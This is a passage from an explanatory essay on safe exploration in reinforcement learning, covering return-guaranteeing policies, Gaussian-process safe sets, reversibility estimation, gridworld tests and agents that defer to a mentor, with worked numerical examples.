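- The middle expectation averages this chance over the recall time and over all the places where the outward policy may have taken the agent by then.
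- E_β averages over the transition functions in the agent's belief β, according to their probabilities.

The recall comes with probability 1 − γ at each step, so for γ = 0.99 it comes after 99 steps on average. The random recall time makes the policy keep a way home open during the whole trip, but nobody actually has to recall the agent, and it may never go home. If the belief gives probability 1 to the agent being able to get home from everywhere, every policy is δ-safe.

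### Three simpler definitions that fail

This definition is rather complicated, and Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to each of three simpler ones.

Safety can depend on the agent's whole policy, so individual states and actions cannot always be labelled safe or unsafe. In the first counterexample to such labelling, the agent's only way out of its home state S is an action that leads to state B with probability 0.8 and to an inescapable state E with probability 0.2. In B it can stick to harmless moves or take a risky action that keeps it in B with probability 0.9 and sends it to E with probability 0.1. If it sticks to harmless moves, it has an 80% chance of getting home whenever the recall comes. If it keeps taking the risky action, its chance falls to 28% after ten tries, and it is certain to end up in E eventually. Both policies leave S by the same action and visit B, so neither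 that action nor B can be labelled safe or unsafe.

Banning the risky action wouldn't solve the problem, because at a safety level of 0.8 the first departure is acceptable and only the second isn't. An agent that goes home from B and sets out again has only a 64% chance of surviving both departures. A list of permitted actions can't allow a departure the first time and forbid it the second.

The formula requires a single return policy for all the worlds in the agent's belief. The second counterexample shows why it isn't enough for a way back to exist in each of those worlds. The agent can go from S to a state B with two exits, and there are two equally likely worlds, with a different exit leading home in each. As in the two-door problem, an agent that doesn't know which world it is in has only a 50% chance of choosing the right exit, even though a way back exists in both.

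The third idea is to average the possible transition functions into one model and check safety in that model. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example with two equally likely worlds, where repeating one action is unsafe but looks safe in the average model. Similarly, suppose that the only way home is over a mountain pass that is permanently open in half of the possible worlds and permanently blocked in the other half. In the average model, each attempt to cross succeeds independently with probability 1/2, so ten attempts give a 99.9% chance of getting home. The true chance is 50% however often the agent tries, because the pass is either open for every attempt or blocked for every attempt.

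### Two plans in place of one hard problem

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that working out which policies are δ-safe is NP-hard in general. Staying at home is always safe, so the hard part is telling which trips are safe. The proof starts from 3SAT, the logic problem of deciding whether all the conditions in a list can hold at once. Each condition requires at least one of three statements to be true, and each statement is a yes-or-no variable or its negation.

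Moldovan and Abbeel turn the puzzle into an environment with a column of three states for each condition, one state for each statement. To get home from a waiting place, the agent must pass through one state in every column, and it can leave a state only if the corresponding statement is true. Under the belief, all combinations of truth values are equally likely. Suppose the agent's policy is to go from home to the waiting place and stay there until the recall. The agent has some chance of getting back exactly when the puzzle has a solution, meaning a combination of truth values that satisfies every condition. With 20 variables, each combination has a probability of 1/2²⁰, so a method that could quickly tell whether this policy is δ-safe for δ = 1/2²⁰ could also quickly solve the puzzle.

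To get round this, Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that is much easier to check. The agent plans with the average transition function p̄ after all, but it pays a penalty for each uncertain move:

c(s, a) = Σₛ′ E_β [ max(0, p̄(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)) ].

This is the expected amount by which the true probability P falls short of the average one, summed over the possible next states. It is 0 for a move whose effects the agent knows. If a move either always works or never does, and the agent assigns probability q to its always working, the penalty is 2q(1 − q), which is largest when q = 1/2.

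With the penalty included, the average model never overstates the agent's chance of getting home. The proof assumes the worst case for every error in the average model, in which the agent is certain to get home from any next state the model makes too likely and cannot get home from any next state it makes too unlikely.

At each step, the agent then does the following:

1. *Plan the way back.* In the average model, find the return policy with the highest chance of getting home, minus penalties. Call the result v(s) for each state s. It is a lower bound on the true chance of getting home from s.
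2. *Plan the way out.* Find the policy that collects the most exploration reward, subject to

   E Σₜ γᵗ [ (1 − γ)v(Sₜ) − γc(Sₜ, Aₜ) ] ≥ δ,

   where Sₜ and Aₜ are the state and action at step t. The first term covers the return from wherever the recall finds the agent, and the second charges for uncertain moves on the way out.
3. *Take one step*, update the belief and plan again.

Value iteration can solve the first problem. The second has a constraint, so Moldovan and Abbeel use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under such limits. The resulting policy may choose at random among several actions, which sometimes made the agent wander aimlessly in the experiments, so they have it take the safest of those actions.

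One of their maps shows how the penalty works. A move east would take the agent to a square from which the way back is open for four of the five possible heights of an unseen square, so its true chance of getting home is 0.8. The penalty for the uncertain move is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In the average model, an attempt works with probability 0.8, and after a failure the agent can try again, so

v = 0.8 + 0.2v − 0.32,

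which gives v = 0.6. Without the penalty, v would be 1, the same mistake as with the mountain pass. Moldovan and Abbeel's explorer does move east if δ is 0.6 or lower, and it refuses if δ is 1, even though the exploration bonus is much higher there. Half the penalty would give exactly the true value of 0.8, and they acknowledge that the penalty in this grid is twice as large as necessary.

### Learning more by risking less

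On one of the maps where R-max gets stuck, the safe explorer uncovers everything. On the other, it at first does not move southeast because it has found no way back. After seeing more of the map from elsewhere, it finds a return route and reclassifies the move as safe. A move doesn't have to be immediately reversible, so the explorer can drop down a cliff if it has found another way back. Moldovan and Abbeel also generated random grids of up to 40 by 40 squares, with walls in some of the squares. The safe explorer uncovered a larger share of these grids than the unconstrained one.

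Moldovan and Abbeel's second experiment simulates a rover similar to NASA's Mars Science Laboratory. Signals from Earth take 16.6 minutes to arrive, and the rover could drive about 20 metres in that time, so it has to decide where it can go without help from Earth. It can stand on slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees without slipping. The experiment divides a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars into 20-metre squares. At these limits, the rover can descend up to 20 metres between neighbouring squares but climb only about 1.75 metres.

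The rover's prior comes from height measurements made from orbit, which are accurate to about a quarter of a metre. As it drives, the rover measures the heights around it, with greater precision at closer range. Its exploration reward is higher where it can reduce its uncertainty more. Moldovan and Abbeel ran the simulation for 15,000 steps and measured how much the rover reduced the *entropy* of its belief about the heights. Entropy measures uncertainty, and halving the standard deviation for one square always reduces it by the same amount.

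| Safety level δ | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

A safety level of 1 was impossible on this terrain because, with normally distributed heights, the rover can never completely rule out a slope that is too steep.

Even at the cautious level of 0.98, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did without a constraint. The constraint took options away, but the unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and could gain little by moving for most of its 15,000 steps. An explorer that learns ten times as fast as a cautious one but gets stuck after 1,000 of 15,000 steps still learns less in total.

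R-max and similar methods are efficient only if the agent can get back from wherever it goes. The constraint compensates when the environment doesn't guarantee this. In an earlier workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel explain that an agent that makes sure it can always return stays within a region whose states are all reachable from one another. The usual guarantees hold inside that region, so the agent eventually explores all of it.

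Within limits, the rover learned more when it accepted more risk. Lowering δ from 0.98 to 0.70 increased the amount learned almost fivefold, presumably because the rover could enter areas that the stricter rule had closed to it. These figures come from one patch of terrain, with a single figure for each level of δ, so the exact ratios are only a rough guide. A rover that accepts a 30% risk could easily have got stuck early in another run.

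Moldovan and Abbeel also tested the third of the faulty definitions, which checks safety in the average model without a penalty. Even with δ set to 0.98, the rover did as badly as with no constraint.

### Where the guarantee stops

The safety level is a probability under the agent's belief, so it is only as accurate as the prior. Suppose only a height of 5 in an unseen square would block the way back. The agent in the grid puts its chance of getting home at 80%. If the real terrain is half 1s and half 5s, the chance is 50%, and the agent will be stranded more than twice as often as it expects.

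The rover's belief also covers only the heights of the terrain. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) point out in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* that Moldovan and Abbeel's agent must know in advance how the observable features of a state determine the dynamics. The rover knows that it can climb a 5-degree slope. Its belief gives a probability of 0 to getting trapped in loose sand on a gentle slope, so if that can happen, no safety level will protect the rover.

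Some later methods learn a recovery policy from experience instead of planning one, and the learned policy may also be less reliable than the designer hopes. In one experiment in *SafeExplorer* (2026), the learned recovery policy for a simulated robot called Ant succeeded only 70 to 91% of the time, compared with 97 to 100% on two other robots. Two existing methods that relied on recovery failed on Ant, with at least 38,000 falls each. The agent kept entering unsafe states, recovery kept failing, and the agent never learned to avoid those states by itself.

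When the prior is right, the penalty can instead make the agent too cautious. Each uncertain move on the way back lowers v by 2(1 − q), twice its chance of failure. If the way back takes five such moves, each with an independent 0.9 probability of working, the agent's true chance of getting home is 59%, but the lower bound is 1 − 5 × 0.2 = 0. The agent may therefore give up on a goal it could have visited at acceptable risk.

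Another weakness is that the guarantee applies to each plan separately, because the algorithm makes the agent's current position its new home at every step. This is harmless if δ = 1, since an agent that can certainly return to each previous position can also return to the first. If δ is lower, the risks accumulate. An agent that takes a new 2% risk a hundred times has only a 13% chance of surviving them all. An agent stuck at the bottom of a crater can also satisfy the constraint by staying there, because that is now its home. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, likewise describe the guarantee as applying at every time step, and add that solving a large linear program at each step is demanding even for small environments. Roderick and colleagues warn that an agent that is only safe with high probability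 at each step is certain to do something dangerous if it runs for long enough.

One remedy is to limit the risk for the entire run and divide that limit among the steps. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) do this for continuous control systems in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*. The chance of ever failing is at most the sum of the chances of failing at each step, so a total risk of 2% over 15,000 steps allows each step a risk of about one in 750,000. Their method needs a backup controller that can keep the system within a known safe region, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's rover has to use its belief to work out a way back. With Moldovan and Abbeel's penalty, a limit that low would probably keep the rover from going anywhere interesting.

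The return rule can also make the agent give up a goal it could easily reach. In the workshop paper, Moldovan and Abbeel assume that the agent can reach its goal and then come back, which they expect to be true of most interesting problems. But if the goal is at the bottom of a pit, a strict return rule forbids the agent from going in, even though it might reach the goal in one move. The rule suits an agent that has more to do after reaching its goal, but not a probe whose mission ends there.

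An agent can also do damage and still get home. If the state records only the rover's position, the rule counts a trip as safe even if the rover crushes a scientific instrument before driving home. If the state also records the instrument's condition, the rover can never return to its original state after crushing it, so the rule counts the trip as unsafe. But a very detailed state would also include the battery's charge and the tracks in the sand, and the rover could then hardly move without making its original state unreachable. Someone has to decide which changes matter, because the ability to return doesn't determine that.

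Designers can add constraints to cover damage. Moldovan and Abbeel's method can also limit the chance of leaving a set of states that an expert has declared safe. They suggest this for helicopters, because experienced pilots can specify the ranges of pitch, roll and speed from which the machine could still land safely. Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) make the distinction in their definition of safety in *Safe Stochastic Explorer*. A state must be safe in itself, with a hazard below a fixed threshold, and it must be *returnable*, meaning that the agent can get back from it to a set of states known to be safe, passing only through states below the threshold. The robot starts with the probabilities of where its movements will take it, including how it might skid, but has to learn where the hazards are.

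## Judging unvisited ground by ground already seen

An agent can learn what most actions do by trying them, but it can't survive trying a fatal one. It therefore has to use the cells it has entered to judge whether a new cell is safe. This works only if different places have something in common. If level ground can give way to a sheer drop at any point, the agent can't tell whether the next cell is safe, however many safe cells it has crossed.

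Moldovan and Abbeel's rover, which kept to plans that would probably let it get home, started with height measurements from orbit. Other methods start with only a small area that the designer knows is safe and an assumption about how similar other places or actions are to those the agent has already tried.

### A safe set that grows

Turchetta and colleagues call their algorithm SafeMDP. The agent knows where each action leads, and the result is always the same. What it doesn't know is the hazard, a number for each state that must stay below a threshold. The designer supplies a bound L on how much the hazard can change per unit of distance. The agent keeps a set of safe states and repeats three steps:

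1. *Certify.* For each state in the safe set, work out the highest hazard that the readings so far allow. Add L times the distance to any other state. If the sum is still within the threshold, that other state counts as certified.
2. *Check the way in and the way back.* Admit a certified state only if the agent can get there in one move from the old safe set and can return to that set through certified states.
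3. *Measure.* Find the admitted states where a favourable reading might certify new ground. Go to the one with the most uncertain hazard and take a reading.

Suppose a rover is in cell 4 of a row of seven. It can stand on slopes of up to 30 degrees, and the slope changes by at most 10 degrees from one cell to the next. The rover can drive both ways between neighbouring cells, except from cell 6 back up to cell 5, where the step is too high to climb. A one-way track leads from cell 7 to cell 4. The rover's first reading in a cell is accurate to within 3 degrees, and further readings improve this to 1 degree. To shorten the example, the rover may measure two cells in a round, and every reading happens to equal the true slope.

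| Slope in degrees | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 | Cell 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 28 | 24 | 17 | 12 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
| Highest possible after round 1 | 45 | 35 | 25 | 15 | 25 | 35 | 45 |
| Highest possible after round 2 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 22 | 32 |
| Highest possible after round 3 | 35 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

In round 1, the rover measures cell 4 and finds a slope of at most 15 degrees. Cells 3 and 5 can therefore be no steeper than 25 degrees, so the rover admits both.

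In round 2, it measures those two cells and admits cell 2, whose slope is at most 30 degrees. Cell 6 also passes the slope test, but it stays out because the rover couldn't climb back to cell 5, and the only other way back runs through cell 7, which might be as steep as 32 degrees.

In round 3, the rover takes more readings in cells 2 and 5. The limit for cell 5 falls from 12 to 10, which lowers the limit for cell 7 to 30. Now the rover has a certified way back from cell 6, so it admits that cell. It can't admit cell 7 until the next round because it can't get there in one move from the old set.

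The rover never enters cell 1, although the slope there is only 28 degrees, because even an exact reading of 24 degrees in cell 2 would mean the slope in cell 1 could be as high as 34 degrees. If the goal is in cell 1, the rover never reaches it, even though it could have done so safely.

### What Turchetta and colleagues proved and tested

SafeMDP gets its limits from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at nearby places are strongly correlated. The designer chooses how quickly the correlation fades with distance. After some readings, the process gives a best estimate and a standard deviation for every place, including places the agent hasn't visited. With the settings Turchetta and colleagues used for Martian terrain, the standard deviation of each height is 10 metres before any measurements. One exact measurement reduces it to about 0.9 metres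 at a distance of one metre, but only to 7 metres at a distance of ten.

The agent assumes that the true hazard is within √β standard deviations of the best estimate. Turchetta and colleagues prove that if the hazard is as smooth as the designer assumed and β is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the agent never enters an unsafe state. This guarantee covers the whole run, whereas Moldovan and Abbeel's applies to each plan separately. After a finite number of readings, the agent also finds every state that it could certify with readings accurate to ε. Halving ε at least quadruples their bound on the number of readings.

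They tested the algorithm at the same coordinates on Mars as Moldovan and Abbeel, using a 120 by 70 metre area divided into one-metre squares. Their model treats the ground as flat, so that every move succeeds, and counts a climb that is too steep as a hazard. This lets an algorithm that must know its transitions handle unmapped terrain. In 525 rounds, the rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of a crater that it couldn't have left.

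Simpler explorers did worse. One ignored the need to return and soon reached a place where it had no safe way to continue. Another made sure it could return but ignored the hazard. Every climb is possible in the flat model, so it drove over the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. A third respected both conditions but measured the most uncertain places instead of the most useful ones, and it covered only a small part of the safe area.

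The rover in the test was much bolder than the theorem permits. The theorem sets

β = 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ),

where t is the number of readings, B limits how irregular the hazard can be, and γ is the most information that t readings could provide. For δ = 0.05 and γ = 1, the margin is already about 90 standard deviations at the first reading. Turchetta and colleagues used a fixed β of 2, a margin of 1.4 standard deviations. That leaves a chance of about 8% that a borderline move is steeper than the limit, although they set the limit at 25 degrees for a rover that can climb 30. The test shows that looser settings can work on one piece of terrain, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

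### When the agent doesn't know where its actions lead

In *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues (2019) drop the assumption that the agent knows its transitions, and their agent has no hazard readings either. It counts a state as safe if it can get back from there to the starting area. They assume that an action in a given state always has the same result, and that similar actions in similar states have similar results. If the agent takes the same action in two states a distance d apart, the outcomes are at most L_s·d apart. If it takes two different actions in the same state, the outcomes are at most L_a times the distance between the actions apart. Each past observation therefore limits where an untried action can lead, and the agent takes the action only if every outcome consistent with its observations is safe.

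One test robot jumps along a line. The ground is firm between −3 and 3 and gets muddier further out, until at 9 the robot can't move at all. Here L_s is 3. Suppose the robot has seen that a jump of −3 from position 3 takes it to 0. From position 4, the same jump must land within 3 of 0, which is all firm ground, so position 4 is safe even though the robot has never been there. From position 5, the jump could land anywhere between −6 and 6, which includes ground not yet known to be safe. But once the robot has gone to 4, it can observe that a jump of −4 from there takes it to 0.67. The same jump from position 5 must then land between −2.33 and 3.67, which is all now known to be safe, so position 5 is safe too.

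This guarantee holds with certainty if the constants are right. But the method scales poorly. Bıyık and colleagues note that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and both of their tests were one-dimensional. In the mud, a robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few jumps. But caution alone didn't make the robots efficient. On a hilly line, where the jumps were too short to carry a robot over the edge, one that jumped at random learned more than one that chose at random among safe jumps. The best explorer picked the jumps that removed the most uncertainty about outcomes, but even it hadn't found the whole safe region of the hilly line after 600 actions.

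If actions have random outcomes, seeing a result once isn't enough. Roderick and colleagues therefore give the agent *analogies*. Their example is a tightrope walker who practises on a rope a few feet off the ground before crossing between two tall buildings. The designer specifies which step on the low rope corresponds to which step on the high one, and how much the probabilities of corresponding results can differ in total. The agent can then learn about the high rope without setting foot on it.

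Before each step, this agent must know every place it might end up, including the unlikely ones. Roderick and colleagues therefore assume a known smallest probability τ for any possible outcome, like p_min for the stuck door. On the way back to safe ground, each action must also have an analogue in the safe set that differs from it by at most τ/4. Suppose τ is 0.1. If a step on the low rope never ends in a fall, the chance of a fall on the high rope is at most 0.025. Since every possible outcome has a probability of at least 0.1, that chance must be 0.

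Roderick and colleagues' algorithm, Analogous Safe-state Exploration, plans an optimistic route to the reward but follows it only after establishing that the whole route is safe. Until then, the agent tries analogous actions that would show whether the route is safe. The designer tells the agent which actions are immediately dangerous, but the agent must learn which ones lead to a position where every available action is dangerous, as when a walker loses its balance. Roderick and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action and makes only a polynomial number of clearly inferior choices.

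"Inferior" here means inferior to the best policy that can always return to the starting area, so this agent, like the rover, gives up any goal from which it cannot return.

In one experiment, the agent jumps between islands in a grid. Analogous Safe-state Exploration reached no unsafe states. Three other learners had the same analogies but not the safety rule. On average, R-max reached 5,016 unsafe states, an ε-greedy learner reached 915, and an optimistic learner that explores only towards the goal reached 85.

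Safe Stochastic Explorer, a method by Shinde and colleagues, is for a robot that has a model of how it might skid but not of where the hazards are. The robot makes a move only if every cell it might land in is safe and has a guaranteed way back. In their grid test, a move went as intended 35% of the time and otherwise slipped diagonally. The robot reached its goal in all 80 trials without entering an unsafe cell. A comparable method that ignored the randomness when expanding the set of cells it treated as safe reached the goal in 35% of trials and entered an unsafe cell in the other 65%.

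When the robot moves in continuous space, tracking these sets takes too much computation, so Shinde and colleagues no longer guarantee that the robot can get back. In 425 runs, the robot reached the goal 70% of the time and became unsafe 7% of the time, against 42% and 50% for the comparison method.

Shinde and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that had to push its way through identical-looking containers, weighing between 0.25 and 5 kilograms, without tipping any of them more than 18 degrees. A container's response can't be predicted, so the method treats it as random motion. The arm succeeded in 82% of trials and tipped a container too far in 4%. When the researchers set the method to assume more randomness, the arm tipped none too far but succeeded in only 76%. The way back isn't guaranteed here either, because the containers move and may block it.

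| Method | What the agent knows | What it must learn | Assumed similarity | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeMDP | Where each action leads | The hazard | The hazard changes smoothly with distance | With high probability, no unsafe state in the whole run, and the agent finds everything it can certify |
| The jumping robots | How to move within the starting area | Where each action leads, without randomness | Similar actions in similar states have similar results | No unsafe state, with certainty |
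| Analogous Safe-state Exploration | Which actions are immediately dangerous, and the smallest possible probability | The probability of each outcome | The designer lists analogous actions and how much they can differ | With high probability, no dangerous action in the whole run, and nearly the best reward available to a policy that can always return |
| Safe Stochastic Explorer, on a grid | The probability of each outcome | The hazard | The hazard changes smoothly with distance | With high probability, no unsafe state, and always a way back |

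Researchers have since extended such guarantees to continuous systems with unknown dynamics. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) proves that an agent starting in a known safe set can explore the dynamics as fully as safety allows, to within a chosen tolerance and in a limited time. Goodall and Belardinelli use a Gaussian process to model the dynamics themselves.

### Trained agents on an island

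None of these guarantees covers an ordinary neural network that learns by trial and error. The DeepMind paper *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests two such agents in small environments designed for studying safety problems. In one, a robot has to cross an island to reach its goal. It isn't waterproof, so the run ends if it enters the water. At every step the robot can observe how many moves away the nearest water is.

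This reading of the distance to water would support the same kind of reasoning as SafeMDP, because it changes by at most 1 per move. At a distance of 2 or more, no single move can end in the water. At a distance of 1, at least one neighbouring cell is water, so the robot should step only onto cells it already knows are dry.

The two agents, Rainbow and A2C, both learned to reach the goal within a million steps of training, but they entered the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could treat the distance as a constraint, so both ignored it. They could learn from entering the water only because the environment restarted after every accident.

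The island is still used as a test, for instance in *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025). In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), Mani, Mai and colleagues found the opposite failure on four versions of the island. An agent that saw only a picture of the grid fell into the water early in training and came to overestimate the danger everywhere. It ended up moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out. An agent that also received the distance to the water learned which cells were risky, explored more of the island and reached the goal.

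Most environments don't provide such a reading, so Mani and colleagues train a second network to estimate one. After each run, they label every state with the number of steps the agent took from there to reach an unsafe state, or with a maximum value if it never reached one. The network learns to predict how soon danger is likely to follow each state, and the agent receives this prediction along with its usual observation. These agents learned faster and failed less often in simulated driving, navigation and pen-handling tasks. Because the network learns about danger from the agent's own failures, it can make failures rarer but can't prevent the first one.

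### Learning from the order of events

In another of the DeepMind environments, a box blocks the agent's way, and the agent can push it into a position from which it can't be retrieved. Rainbow and A2C did not take this into account. The researchers suggested that agents might learn which of their actions are reversible and be penalized for the others. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to do this without telling the agent which actions are irreversible.

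Grinsztajn and colleagues use the order of events to estimate whether a change can be undone. In recordings of a room, a door may be open first and shut later, or the other way round, but a vase is always intact before it is broken. They take pairs of observations from the same run, shuffle them and train a network to predict which came first. If the network predicts the order with near certainty, the change between the two is probably irreversible.

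Suppose an action takes the agent from state s to state s′, and let q be the probability that s comes after s′ when both appear in a run. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that the agent's chance of returning to s under its present policy is at most 2q. If q is 0.05, the chance is at most 10%. But q may be low because the agent never tried to go back, so they rule this out by assuming that it takes every available action with probability at least ρ. Then, if the action can be undone within K steps, q must be at least ρᴷ/2.

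This bound becomes very weak when undoing an action takes many steps. The paper's example is from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, where one push against a wall takes at least 17 moves to undo. For a player who chooses among four moves at random, the bound is about 3 in 100 billion. With a bound that small, no realistic number of recordings could distinguish such a push from a permanent one. In practice, the network's estimates in Sokoban were still highly accurate.

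Sokoban is hard for a learning agent because the agent can easily get a box stuck and then waste the rest of the attempt. Grinsztajn and colleagues gave an existing agent a penalty for moves that the network classified as irreversible. The agent learned to solve all 1,000 levels in their set consistently, and it outperformed the same agent without the penalty. A penalty suits this game better than a ban because a player sometimes has to make an irreversible move, such as pushing a box onto a marked square in a corner.

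They also tried a ban, in which the agent draws another action whenever the network classifies the first one as too hard to reverse. In one test, an agent had to reach a goal by a stone path without trampling the grass beside it. With the ban, it learned to do so without damaging any grass, though more slowly. However, the network had already trained on recordings of an agent that moved at random and damaged the grass. That is acceptable if the recordings come from a simulator, but a robot without one would have to do the damage itself to collect them.

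### When the similarity assumption is wrong

Suppose the designer wrongly sets L to 20 degrees per cell instead of 10. Even a perfect reading of 12 degrees in cell 4 then allows up to 32 degrees in cells 3 and 5, so the rover never leaves its starting cell, no matter how many more readings it takes there.

Now suppose L is 10 but cell 7 is the edge of a crevasse, with a slope of 60 degrees. The readings in cells 2 to 5 are the same as before, and after round 3 the rover still concludes that cell 7 is no steeper than 30. It drops into cell 6, planning to return through cell 7. In cell 6 it reads a slope of 14, which seems to confirm that the ground ahead is gentle. The rover can now only stay in cell 6 for good or drive into the crevasse.

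Shinde and colleagues had milder versions of both problems. They attribute most of their robot's unsafe moves and failed attempts in continuous space to poorly chosen Gaussian process settings. When they fitted the settings to dense samples of the environment, the correlation faded so quickly with distance that the robot became too cautious, so they also tested settings that made the correlation fade a little more slowly.

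Learned similarity can mislead an agent too. If an agent always happens to visit one room before another, the network of Grinsztajn and colleagues will probably classify the move between them as irreversible, even though the agent could walk straight back. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by training the network on agents with varied, changing behaviour. Rainbow and A2C made the opposite mistake in another of the DeepMind environments, where they learned to cross a lake of lava by a bridge. When the DeepMind researchers moved the bridge by one cell, the agents behaved erratically, and some ran straight at the lava.

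An agent could estimate L from its own observations instead of relying on the designer. Bıyık and colleagues consider this for their constants, but they point out that the agent's guarantee would no longer be certain. The next step could bring a larger change than any the agent has seen so far.

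## A learner that can ask a mentor

A mentor may already know what an agent can't safely find out for itself. An agent facing the two doors, one of which is a trap, can avoid any regret by asking a single question of a mentor who knows the right door.

A large environment can contain many such choices, and the agent often can't tell which of its choices are dangerous. It could ask at every step, but that would save the mentor little work. Theorists therefore want both the agent's average regret per step and the share of steps on which it asks to shrink towards zero.

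### A mentor who avoids traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound for an agent that can delegate single decisions to a mentor. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis specifies both the transition function and the mentor's behaviour. When the agent delegates, the mentor acts in its place, and the agent observes the action and its result. The algorithm adds a safety check to posterior sampling, in which the agent repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its belief and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent delegates if the mentor would never take that action under at least one hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise, it takes the action. The agent also drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold.

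In every state, the mentor must avoid actions that lose value in the long run and must take the best long-run action with probability greater than some fixed ε, but it doesn't have to be good at the task.

For example, suppose a hall has three doors. One leads to a trap, one to a room with a reward of 0.5 and one to a room with a reward of 1. After visiting either room, the agent returns to the hall. The mentor avoids the trap but otherwise picks at random, so it averages 0.75 per visit. At first, any door the agent wants to try is a trap under another hypothesis, so it delegates to the mentor. The mentor has a 50% chance of using the best door each time, so the agent delegates twice on average. Once the agent sees the mentor use that door, it knows the door is safe, uses it on every later visit and earns more than the mentor. If the mentor always chose the room worth 0.5, the agent would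 have no safe way to find the better one.

Let H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps the agent takes into account. Kosoy proves that the total regret grows at most as H^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most as H^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an agent with H = 10,000 loses at most 10% of the reward and delegates at most ten times. With H = 100 million, it loses at most 1% and delegates at most 100 times. The constants matter, though, because both bounds also grow roughly as N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses, so 100 times as many hypotheses make the bounds about 1,000 times as large. The designer must also choose γ in advance, because the algorithm's settings depend on it.

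### A mentor in a world already in danger

The first condition on the mentor is stricter than it looks. If a catastrophe may strike at any step until somebody prevents it, every delay loses some long-run value. Only a mentor who already takes the best course of action against the catastrophe then meets the condition, and such a mentor has little need for the agent.

Kosoy also derived a regret bound for weaker mentors. It divides the states into dangerous ones, where the catastrophe still threatens, and safe ones, where someone has averted it. The mentor must meet the original conditions in the safe states, but in the dangerous ones it may lose long-run value at a small rate δ. The bound depends on δ and on how long the best policy takes to end the danger.

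In Kosoy's example, a plan is a string of binary digits. Only one complete plan averts the catastrophe, and carrying out any other brings it on. When the mentor sees the right plan, it sometimes carries it out, and it almost always rejects a wrong one. Otherwise it adds and deletes digits at random. With 20 digits there are about a million plans, so the mentor alone needs more than a million steps on average. If the catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance of striking at each step, it will very probably strike before the mentor carries out the right plan.

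Suppose an agent has a list of ten candidate plans. It can enter each one and let the mentor decide whether to carry it out. If the mentor accepts the right plan half the time, ten tries for each candidate take about 600 steps in all, and the risk of catastrophe over those steps is 0.6%. The mentor only has to recognise a good plan, which is much easier here than finding one.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

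Kosoy's guarantee requires a finite list of hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow any countable set of world-models, including all computable ones. Their agent is deliberately pessimistic:

1. Take the most probable models, one after another, until together they cover a fraction β of the belief, such as 95%.
2. Find the policy that does best in the worst of these models. Call its value there the pessimistic value.
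3. Draw one world-model and one model of the mentor from the belief, and work out how well that mentor would do in that world. Defer to the real mentor if the result beats the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is 0.

Cohen and Hutter assume that real rewards never fall below some small positive number. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's from wherever the agent is, and that the probability that the agent defers to the mentor goes to 0.

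Their safety result concerns events that have never happened, such as a fire in a laboratory. Consider a world that behaves exactly like the true one until the first fire and gives zero reward forever after. Nothing the agent sees before a fire can count against this world. If β is high enough to keep it among the plausible models, starting a fire has a pessimistic value of 0, so the agent does something else or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

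(1 − β) / (c·w),

where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the prior probability of the fire world divided by w. If c is 1/1,000 and w is 1/100, getting this limit down to 1% requires β = 0.9999999. The designer doesn't have to define the event or even think of it, as long as a program of limited running time could recognise it.

The fire world works like the punishing world in AIXI's dogmatic prior, in that both discourage the agent from trying something new by predicting that harm will follow. But the pessimistic agent has a mentor who may try it first, and if the mentor does so even once without harm, the agent can rule out the fire world.

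The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, heads earns 1 and tails earns 1/2, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent chooses heads more than half the time. They also argue informally that it should outperform human mentors on complex tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. The agent is practical only with very simple sets of models, and the theorem gives no rate at which it catches up with the mentor.

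A simpler design does have a rate. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) let the agent believe that rewards can be as low as −L, although actual rewards are between 0 and 1. After a run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It defers to a mentor whenever its expected value falls to −1 or below. With L = 999, believing there is a 0.2% chance of getting the worst reward forever is enough to make it defer.

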